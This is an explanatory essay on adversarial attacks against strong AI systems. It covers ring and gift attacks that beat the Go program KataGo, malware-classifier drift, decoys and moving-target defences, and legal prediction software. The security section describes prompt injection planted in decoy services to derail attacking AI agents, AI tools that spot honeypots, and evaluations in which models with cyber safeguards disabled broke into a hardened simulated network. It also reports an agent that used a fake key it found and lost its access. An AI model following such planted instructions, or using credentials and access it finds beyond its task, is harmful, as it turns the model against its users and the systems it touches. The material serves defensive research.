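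An untrained program would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo that played without search. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games, and finally raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained this way used a cruder trick. It staked out one corner and scattered stones that looked dead across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it rated the game as won. The adversary passed too, and because the scattered stones still counted, KataGo didn't score the territory around them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When they barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary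 lost every game. They then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new adversary learned to capture rings.

Strange moves alone were not enough to beat KataGo consistently. Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that played at random, played at random near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The program that played near the edge won 45% of its games as White when KataGo did not search, but none of the programs did well once KataGo used even four visits of search per move.

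Training the ring-capturing adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train the KataGo network it faced. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### What search could not repair

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it searches more than about 128 visits per move. The adversary, using 600 visits, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where KataGo would take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

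The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel in those games to save time, which makes it somewhat weaker at a given number of visits. It was still far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

More search does help. For each of ten games KataGo lost, Pelrine found the last position from which it could still have won. At 1,600 visits KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions, and at 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had also trained against deeper search, and it learned to set traps that took longer to close. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the ring was captured an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games an earlier version of the adversary played against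 weaker search. Wang and colleagues then took five lost positions from games at a million visits and let KataGo search each with a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The adversary then played over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. The search that worked against KataGo may have hurt the adversary on KGS, because it chose moves as if people would reply like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference.

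The ring attack therefore requires the adversary to play moves far worse than the best ones available. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up one capture, and if the capture fails, it loses by a wide margin.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine first built a small group and got the program to surround it, which created the ring. He then surrounded the ring loosely and made its capture certain before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

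Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. He beat it even after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

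The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents often played something else. But other people have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and two other strong programs, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to a new opponent better than the program that found it.

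Pelrine also needed far less evidence than the poker professionals did against Libratus, because he could watch a ring being captured and see exactly what had gone wrong.

### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. He spent hours adding pairs of examples in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

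Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study that included several of the same researchers, tested this defence and two others. They attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries:

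| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
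| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker's share includes the cost of any earlier adversary that the new one was built from.

Training KataGo on attack positions cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Training the adversary further against the defended program raised its win rate back to 92%, using only 8% as much compute as the defence. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one.

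Tseng and colleagues also started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to capture rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the gift attack, which depends on a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because that would repeat an earlier position. Since KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

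Above about 1,000 visits, the gift attack no longer works well, because a deeper search finds the danger. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, compares this to a horizon problem like the one that limited Deep Blue. Pelrine could carry out the attack when KataGo played without search, but he failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He thinks the program must search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, a balance that is hard for a person to control.

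In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, longer rings and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. They developed it from an existing ring adversary in 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

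Pelrine also learned these attacks. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first new ring attack. With the larger rings, he succeeded on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could train it against an attack only after someone had found one. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both steps. They trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would keep its ability to play ordinary Go.

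KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against and kept beating the earlier ones. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries captured rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knew how to defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately.

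A fairer test of the defence uses an attacker that played no part in the nine rounds, and Tseng and colleagues trained two. One left many of its own stones open to immediate capture and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other began each game by passing several times and won 91% at 512 visits. In one game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, a commentary on the project's website, it did not place a stone until move 9, and the researchers could only guess why this helped.

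At 4,096 visits, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, so the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection against new attacks when it could search. But training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. KataGo also became a slightly weaker player, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs vulnerable to ring attacks almost certainly all use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

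Tseng's team trained their program from scratch by self-play until, at 32,768 visits, it reached about the level of a top human professional. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after Ryan Li chose the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo had also played badly. KataGo's developers had fixed this by adding positions to its training, but Tseng's team had not given their program those positions.

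The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training alone took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer, a high ratio because the transformer had much less training than KataGo. But Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and this was the easiest to carry out of the attacks he tried in this study.

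The network had only 16 layers, but Tseng and colleagues think a slightly deeper one would do no better, because the program also misjudges rings on small boards, where less information has to travel across the network. They constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they moved a single stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%.

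### Why self-play may leave the gap

Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely explanation. When a network plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. The side that could attack a ring rates it as safe and plays elsewhere, so the ring's owner rarely loses it and neither side learns that rings can be captured.

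The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. Games like rock-paper-scissors have such cycles, and self-play can go around them without settling. In theory, though, an idealised form of self-play approaches an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues had reason to expect strong Go programs to come close to such a strategy, because earlier research suggested that at high levels of skill, a player who beats the champion should also beat everyone the champion beats.

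The transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as further self-play made it stronger. A very early version of KataGo was harder to beat with some of the later attacks. Pelrine's analysis suggests that this version was no better at recognising the traps but often made unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save the group.

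The argument that self-play is the cause still rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Tseng and colleagues did not train a comparable program by another method, and they accept that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year and still failed on rings of a slightly different shape.

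Other training methods might work better. A program could train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind's AlphaStar did for the video game StarCraft, or use methods designed to approach an equilibrium, as poker programs do. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Libratus made similar updates each night, but it could identify exactly which bets its model lacked, whereas KataGo has no list of the positions it misjudges.

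### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

In 2023 an online post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players could beat the best of them. People who call KataGo superhuman usually mean that its average results are overwhelming. ELF OpenGo, an older program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger.

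Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. In their test, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand a program's next few moves to a person of ordinary skill, who has no hindsight. The program fails if there is any point at which that person would reliably do much better than the program. Every Go program they examined fails. An amateur who took over in time could save the ring virtually every time by capturing the stones inside it.

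KataGo is superhuman on average but not in every position, and the disagreement is largely about whether "superhuman" should describe a program's average play or its play in every position. A rating predicts how a program will do against opponents who are trying to play good Go, but it is a poor guide to how the program will do against an opponent who plays bad Go for 180 moves to capture one group.

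A match in July 2026 gave a better idea of KataGo's lead in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. A Chinese newspaper report, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin thought, and values the two extra stones at about 17 points.

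Shin also steered the play, but to protect a lead rather than to reach positions KataGo would misjudge. After losing the first game badly, he chose the Flying Dagger in the second because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves a program less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided fights, secured territory and won by 11.5 points. His approach depended on having a lead, whereas Pelrine won after giving a version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

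### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept training it. The release notes collected under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) cover April 2025 to May 2026 and do not mention ring attacks. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the earlier defences came from new training positions, not changes to the program itself.

An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 deals with blind spots during analysis. If a user steps through a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can use that move in its analysis when the user steps back to earlier positions. The feature is off by default, and it would not help KataGo in a game, because players cannot take back moves.

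In May 2026 KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers, and by August the program could use them to play. Transformers may make it stronger, but Tseng's experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the network will remove the weakness.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Their adversaries may well fail against a current network, since earlier adversaries failed whenever KataGo had trained on their attacks, but a newly trained adversary would probably still succeed. At 4,096 visits, new adversaries won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. The adversaries were trained differently, so the rise does not show that KataGo was getting worse, but it gives no sign that KataGo was close to withstanding new adversaries.

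## Computer security: unfamiliar attacks and shifting defences

KataGo kept losing to slightly altered versions of attacks it had trained on. Malware detectors have a similar weakness, and attackers constantly alter their malware. Defenders have also tried making their own computer networks unfamiliar or misleading to the AI systems that attack them.

### How a malware classifier learns

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing passwords. A malware classifier learns from labelled examples to tell malware from harmless software. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a typical classifier on 2.6 million files.

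The researchers took their labels from about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded unclear cases. Software then turned each Windows file into a list of 2,568 numbers describing features such as its size, the text inside it and its digital signature. The researchers used these lists to train 500 decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees give any new file a score, and the defender decides how high a score should raise an alarm.

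The classifier learns only which features were common in the files that antivirus products had flagged, not why a file is harmful. Those associations weaken as attackers write new programs and as harmless software changes, for instance when a new version of Android gives apps new functions. Researchers call this concept drift.

### Testing in time order

For years, many published tests hid this drift. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-tested two well-known Android classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

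F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When Pendlebury and colleagues mixed apps from all three years at random, training on nine-tenths and testing on the rest, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83, where 1 is a perfect score. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Random mixing inflates the score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. It is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training set, which makes the other members easy to recognise. In actual use, some malware belongs to families that did not exist when the classifier was trained.

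Retraining helps, but someone has to label the new apps. Pendlebury and colleagues had each classifier pick out the apps it was least certain about each month, then retrained it with the correct labels. The scores below are averages over the two years:

| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
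| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

One cited estimate is that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps takes about nine days, while labelling all of them takes 900 days and gains nothing over labelling a quarter. Checking only the apps that the classifier picks out works well against natural drift. It would be less useful against a deliberate attack that the classifier confidently misjudges, as KataGo misjudged its rings, because the classifier would not pick out those apps.

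Newer classifiers also perform worse on later apps. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. One standard classifier had an average F1 of 0.92 when the test apps came from the same period as its training data, 0.40 when they were newer, and 0.36 when the gap was even longer. Results varied widely between test periods. Given one malicious and one harmless app from the later periods, the classifier still gave the malicious one a higher score more than 80% of the time. Some of the fall in F1 may therefore come from an alarm threshold that no longer suits newer apps, which is easier to correct than a loss of the ability to tell malicious apps from harmless ones.

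Detectors built on language models may lose less accuracy over time. According to *Moirae* (2026), one such detector stayed about 87% to 92% accurate on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector trained on earlier apps fell from 92% to 62%. But a language model in use in 2026 was almost certainly trained on text written after 2021, possibly including descriptions of the malware in the test. The comparison may therefore have the same flaw that Pendlebury and colleagues found in earlier work.

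### Files that escaped every scanner

Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on files that first appeared in the 12 weeks after its training period. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless files raised a false alarm, it caught 94.5% of the malware, so ordinary drift over those weeks had only slightly weakened detection.

The classifier did much worse on a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the 70 or so antivirus products had flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues averaged its precision over all levels of recall, where a perfect score is again 1. The score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware.

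Those two scores are not directly comparable, because half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with 2% in the challenge test, and precision falls when malware is rarer. A third test suggests that the rarity of malware explains only a small part of the difference. It mixed 2,709 files from families absent from the training set with the same harmless files. Malware made up under 1% of that test, and the classifier still scored 0.899.

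The challenge files had all already got past other detectors. Most came from the same 12 months as the training data, so they were not unusually new. Different detectors therefore seem to share some weaknesses, much as several Go programs were vulnerable to ring attacks.

Each file in the challenge set was later flagged by at least five antivirus products, so antivirus companies did eventually close these gaps. But the set could not include malware that nobody ever caught, because such a file would have counted as harmless under the labelling rule.

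### Why attackers can afford to fail

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can test malware against it in private, modify the malware until it escapes detection, and release only that version. Suppose the detector catches 94.5% of malicious files, and each new version of the malware has an independent 5.5% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one of *n* versions escapes is 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which is 52% for 13 versions and 94% for 50.

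Real versions of one program resemble each other, so they tend to evade the detector or get caught together, and an attacker may need more attempts than this, though one who learns from each failure may need fewer. The changes also have to leave the program working, which limits how different it can become from what the detector recognises.

Libratus could repair its strategy overnight because its opponents had to reveal every bet they tried. A company whose detector runs on its customers' computers doesn't see the failed attacks that an attacker tries in private. It can run some of its checks on its own servers, where attackers have to reveal their attempts, but it still learns of many gaps in its detector only after someone has exploited them.

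The defender also has to screen every file, harmless or not. If a company screens a million harmless files a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a rate below 0.1%. A defender therefore cannot simply lower the alarm threshold to catch the unfamiliar files too.

### Moving target defence

In a moving target defence, defenders try to make attackers' knowledge go out of date. They keep changing features of the network that an attacker would need to know, such as its machines' addresses, configuration or exact software versions. Only the defender knows the new arrangement, whereas in Chess960 both players can see the starting position.

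Changing a server's address does little to stop an attacker who can guess quickly. Suppose the server could be at any of 1,000 addresses. If it never moves, an attacker who tries each address once will find it after about 500 tries on average. If it jumps to a random address after every try, the average is 1,000. That doubling hardly matters to a program that can make thousands of tries a minute. Changing addresses helps more if the attacker needs hours to gather information and the network changes before they can use it.

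A defender can also run several versions of the same program that arrange their contents differently in memory. An attack that depends on exact positions may then work on one version and fail on the others. But every version will share any mistake in the program's design, such as a page that shows a secret key to anyone who asks.

These methods work best against a fixed script, which resembles a chess program's opening book. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) can inspect the network again after each change and continue from there, as a chess program searches from the position on the board. Like other kinds of deviation, moving target defence also has drawbacks for the side using it, because staff and legitimate software have to keep up with the changes and each extra configuration is another chance to make a mistake.

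### Decoys and planted text

A honeypot is a fake machine or service that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any contact with it suggests an attack. A fake password or access key can serve the same purpose. The defender tries to draw the attacker into territory the defender has prepared, rather than hiding the real system.

Defenders can also take advantage of the fact that AI attackers read whatever text they find. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model is reading, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a defence called Mantis that uses this weakness. When Mantis detects an automated attack, it plants instructions in the replies of decoy services. These lead the attacking model to disrupt its own work or expose the attacker's computer.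 Mantis was more than 95% effective in the paper's experiments.

That result dates from 2024, and attackers have had time to adapt. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, hijacked an AI hacking tool through the servers it was attacking, but then added several layers of protection to the tool. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. It also describes an AI hacking tool that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% without the list. Attackers can thus easily prepare their tools to recognise a decoy that many defenders use unchanged.

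Some newer decoys change during the attack. One system, AgentSnare, adds fake files and services that suit the attacker's actions so far, and leads the attacker to an imitation machine run by a language model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers given three attempts at each of 15 tasks never broke into the real target. Laboratory results like this may not carry over to real-world use. Bridges (2025) found only incremental progress there in *SoK*, a review of research on honeypots and language models.

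Few trials have checked whether decoys add anything to ordinary security. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this on a mock records service with one real weakness, a page that leaked the access key. In two exploratory sessions, a small language model ignored the decoys elsewhere on the service. It read the real key and copied the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to the place where the real key had been and ran 20 attacks, using another small model, on each of three versions of the service:

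| The page that had leaked the key | Attacks that copied the records | Attackers identified and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Still shows the real key | 20 | 0 |
| No longer exists | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak brought the number of successful attacks to zero. The decoy added detection, but the trial could not show whether it would also prevent attacks, because there were none left to prevent. On a real network, the defender does not know about every weakness and cannot remove them all beforehand, so an early alarm is worth more there, provided that someone or something acts on it.

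Ghifiardi also found that decoys can catch legitimate AI agents. In one session, an agent with a legitimate task already had the correct key, but it used the fake one it found instead and lost its access. The old assumption that only attackers touch decoys is less safe when ordinary users send AI agents to do their work.

### A hardened network with no planted route

These trials used small models or simple targets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set a much harder task. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's most secure simulated company network without human help.

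AISI's earlier test networks each contained a weak route that the institute had planted for models to find. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, which was small and weakly defended. The Zero Energy network had stronger security controls and no planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy represented a company doing sensitive commercial research, and that security experts had reviewed the design.

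GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so these did not limit the models' help with hacking as they would in public use.
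- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems. This left the models less to search, but also gave them fewer possible ways in.

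The models also had no internet access, which may have made their task harder. All 12 runs succeeded, which suggests a success rate of at least about 74% on this network under these conditions. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on an attacker's lack of prepared routes. According to Thesis9, AISI saw both models treat the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. It had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

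Zero Energy was well protected but not unusual, since it followed many standard defensive practices. The test shows that these models can find a route nobody planned, but not how well they would perform against a network that kept changing or was full of good decoys. Changing the network's addresses once a day would probably not have hindered the fastest run much. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so if it had started at a random time of day, it would have had about a 78% chance of finishing before the next change.

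An active security team might have made more difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%. If the evasion score reflects how well a model avoids detection, Zero Energy hardly tested the ability that had improved least. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This result may differ from AISI's because Irregular's targets were harder, or because AISI's setup error gave the model a head start.

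Unfamiliar weaknesses still seem to cause the model trouble. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that the model scored 100% on an established test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The new flaws may just have been harder, though, since OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one had become too easy. Even a 39% success rate gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can try many flaws and needs only one to work.

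### The warnings of November 2026

Attacks on real organisations looked less sophisticated. On 24 November, a week before AISI published its result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency said that attackers were not exploiting any "new or novel" weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no abilities they could not already get.

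The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said much the same three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

This does not contradict AISI's result, because the attackers were using different models. The NCSC described criminals who combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI tested two of the strongest models available with their safeguards off. Most attackers in November did not need unfamiliar attacks, because many organisations still had well-known weaknesses and AI let attackers check far more of them.

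Against attacks like these, a defender gains more from fixing known weaknesses than from making a network unusual. An unusual network might delay a ready-made tool, but Ghifiardi's small model went straight to a real leak surrounded by decoys. The Zero Energy result suggests that fixing known weaknesses will not be enough against stronger models. The NCSC responded on the day AISI published that result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience.

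Defenders can use strong models too, and they have some advantages over an outside attacker. They can give a model full access to their systems, let it search for as long as they like and fix what it finds before anyone attacks. AISI staff tried this over two weeks on a test version of their research platform, using several advanced models to look for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real ones.

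## Litigation: when the other side uses prediction software

A litigant who surprises an opponent still has to persuade the judge or jury, whereas a computer attack works or fails without anyone's approval. The opponent here is a person, such as a lawyer or insurance adjuster, who uses the software's estimates to decide whether to settle and for how much.

### What the software covers

Judge analytics is the statistical study of how individual judges have ruled. A lawyer might use it to look up how often a judge has dismissed a certain type of claim before trial. Lawyers can also sort past rulings by court or type of claim. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* lists Lex Machina, Context and Gavelytics as established American products, along with several British start-ups that sell something similar.

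Prediction software can cover only the rulings its makers can get. The French Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) compares several countries. In the United States, judges' names are always public and no law restricts what people do with court records. Federal rulings cost 10 cents a page, and free databases hold millions more. Companies and law firms use these records heavily to predict cases and profile judges. German courts leave an estimated 99% of decisions unpublished. Spain publishes many decisions, but in a format that makes automated analysis difficult.

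Even where all court records are public, a single judge may have decided few relevant cases. Suppose a judge grants a certain request half the time. An estimate based on 400 past rulings will usually be within 5 percentage points of the true rate, but one based on 10 rulings can be off by 30.

### Predicting the US Supreme Court

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a model that predicts whether the court will reverse a lower court's decision. The model uses facts about each case that experts had coded in a database, such as the legal issue, the type of parties and the court the case came from. It also uses figures on each justice's habits, including how often they had voted to reverse or dissented.

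The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past votes. For each of the court's yearly terms from 1816 to 2015, Katz and colleagues trained the model only on earlier terms. They added five trees each term and started a new forest when a justice joined or left. If the model predicted that most of the justices would vote to reverse, they counted that as a predicted reversal.

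Katz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 US Supreme Court case outcomes. The simple rule of guessing whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten terms was right in 67.5%. At the court's recent rate of 70 to 90 decisions a term, that is a difference of about two correct predictions a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Katz and colleagues used hindsight to choose ten terms, which was nearly the best length for the simple rule.

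The model also missed half of all reversals. Its lead over the simple rule shrank under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Katz and colleagues suspect that his court is less predictable than the courts just before it.

None of the model's inputs describes what the lawyers argue, so its prediction would be the same for a brilliant new argument as for a hopeless one. A litigant gains from this gap only if the new argument persuades the justices.

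A tool built on a language model can read the briefs, so it need not have this gap. It would still have no past rulings on a truly new argument to learn from. Tests on old cases can also overstate the tool's accuracy if the model's training data included reports of the outcomes. The same problem can affect tests of malware detectors built on language models.

### Injury claims and Colossus

Insurers have used software to value injury claims since at least the 1990s. The best-known program, Colossus, suggests a payment for pain and suffering. Computerwoche's *Consumer group* reports that, according to the director of insurance at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an advocacy group, more than half of the 20 largest US car and property insurers used Colossus. The CFA warned that such programs do not estimate lost wages or future bills, or consider who was at fault or whether the witnesses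 are believable, according to Insurance Journal's *Some Insurers ‘Low-Balling’ Auto Insurance Claims for Bodily Injury* (2010).

An insurer has to "tune" the program by choosing which of its past claims to base the values on. State regulators spent 18 months examining how Allstate, a large insurer, did this. In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, according to Insurance Journal's *Allstate Settles Claims Software Complaint with States for $10M* (2010).

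The examiners found that Allstate had not tuned Colossus consistently across regions, so two people with the same injury might have received different offers. ProgramBusiness reports that they also found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. But a New York regulator told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the examiners had found no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims".

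The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) disagreed. Its *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012) announced a report that drew on newly released court documents and was written mainly by a former longtime insurance executive. It described several ways insurers could lower payments, such as leaving out expensive claims when tuning the software or cutting every result by a fixed percentage. Fox Business' *Insurers manipulate software to underpay injury claims* gives the alleged saving as up to 15% to 20%.

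Both findings may be right, because the regulators examined one company and the CFA wrote about the whole industry. But the CFA was campaigning for stricter regulation, and its evidence that insurers *can* tune the software downwards does not show how many did.

One way for a claimant's lawyer to respond to such software is to make sure that the medical records state every diagnosis, symptom and treatment clearly enough for the adjuster to enter them. This corrects the program's information, but the case stays within the program's coverage, and the correction does not help if the program is tuned to value claims too low.

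A claimant can also sue. A jury does not have to follow the program's figure, and it can judge the witnesses' credibility, which the program leaves out. That helps a claimant who makes a good witness and hurts one who doesn't.

But going to trial is expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Colossus would have valued a claim at $25,000, but the insurer has tuned it to give values 20% lower, so the adjuster offers $20,000. The claimant has a 70% chance of winning $40,000 at trial, and a trial would cost the claimant $10,000 more than settling. The trial is worth 0.7 × $40,000 − $10,000 = $18,000 on average, so the claimant is better off taking the $20,000, even though a jury would probably award twice as much. An insurer could therefore underpay many people by amounts too small to be worth a trial.

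The insurer would lose even more by going to trial. If its own costs were also $10,000, it would expect to pay $38,000 in all, so both sides would do better with any settlement between $18,000 and $38,000. A lawyer who is known to take cases to trial may get a higher offer without a trial.

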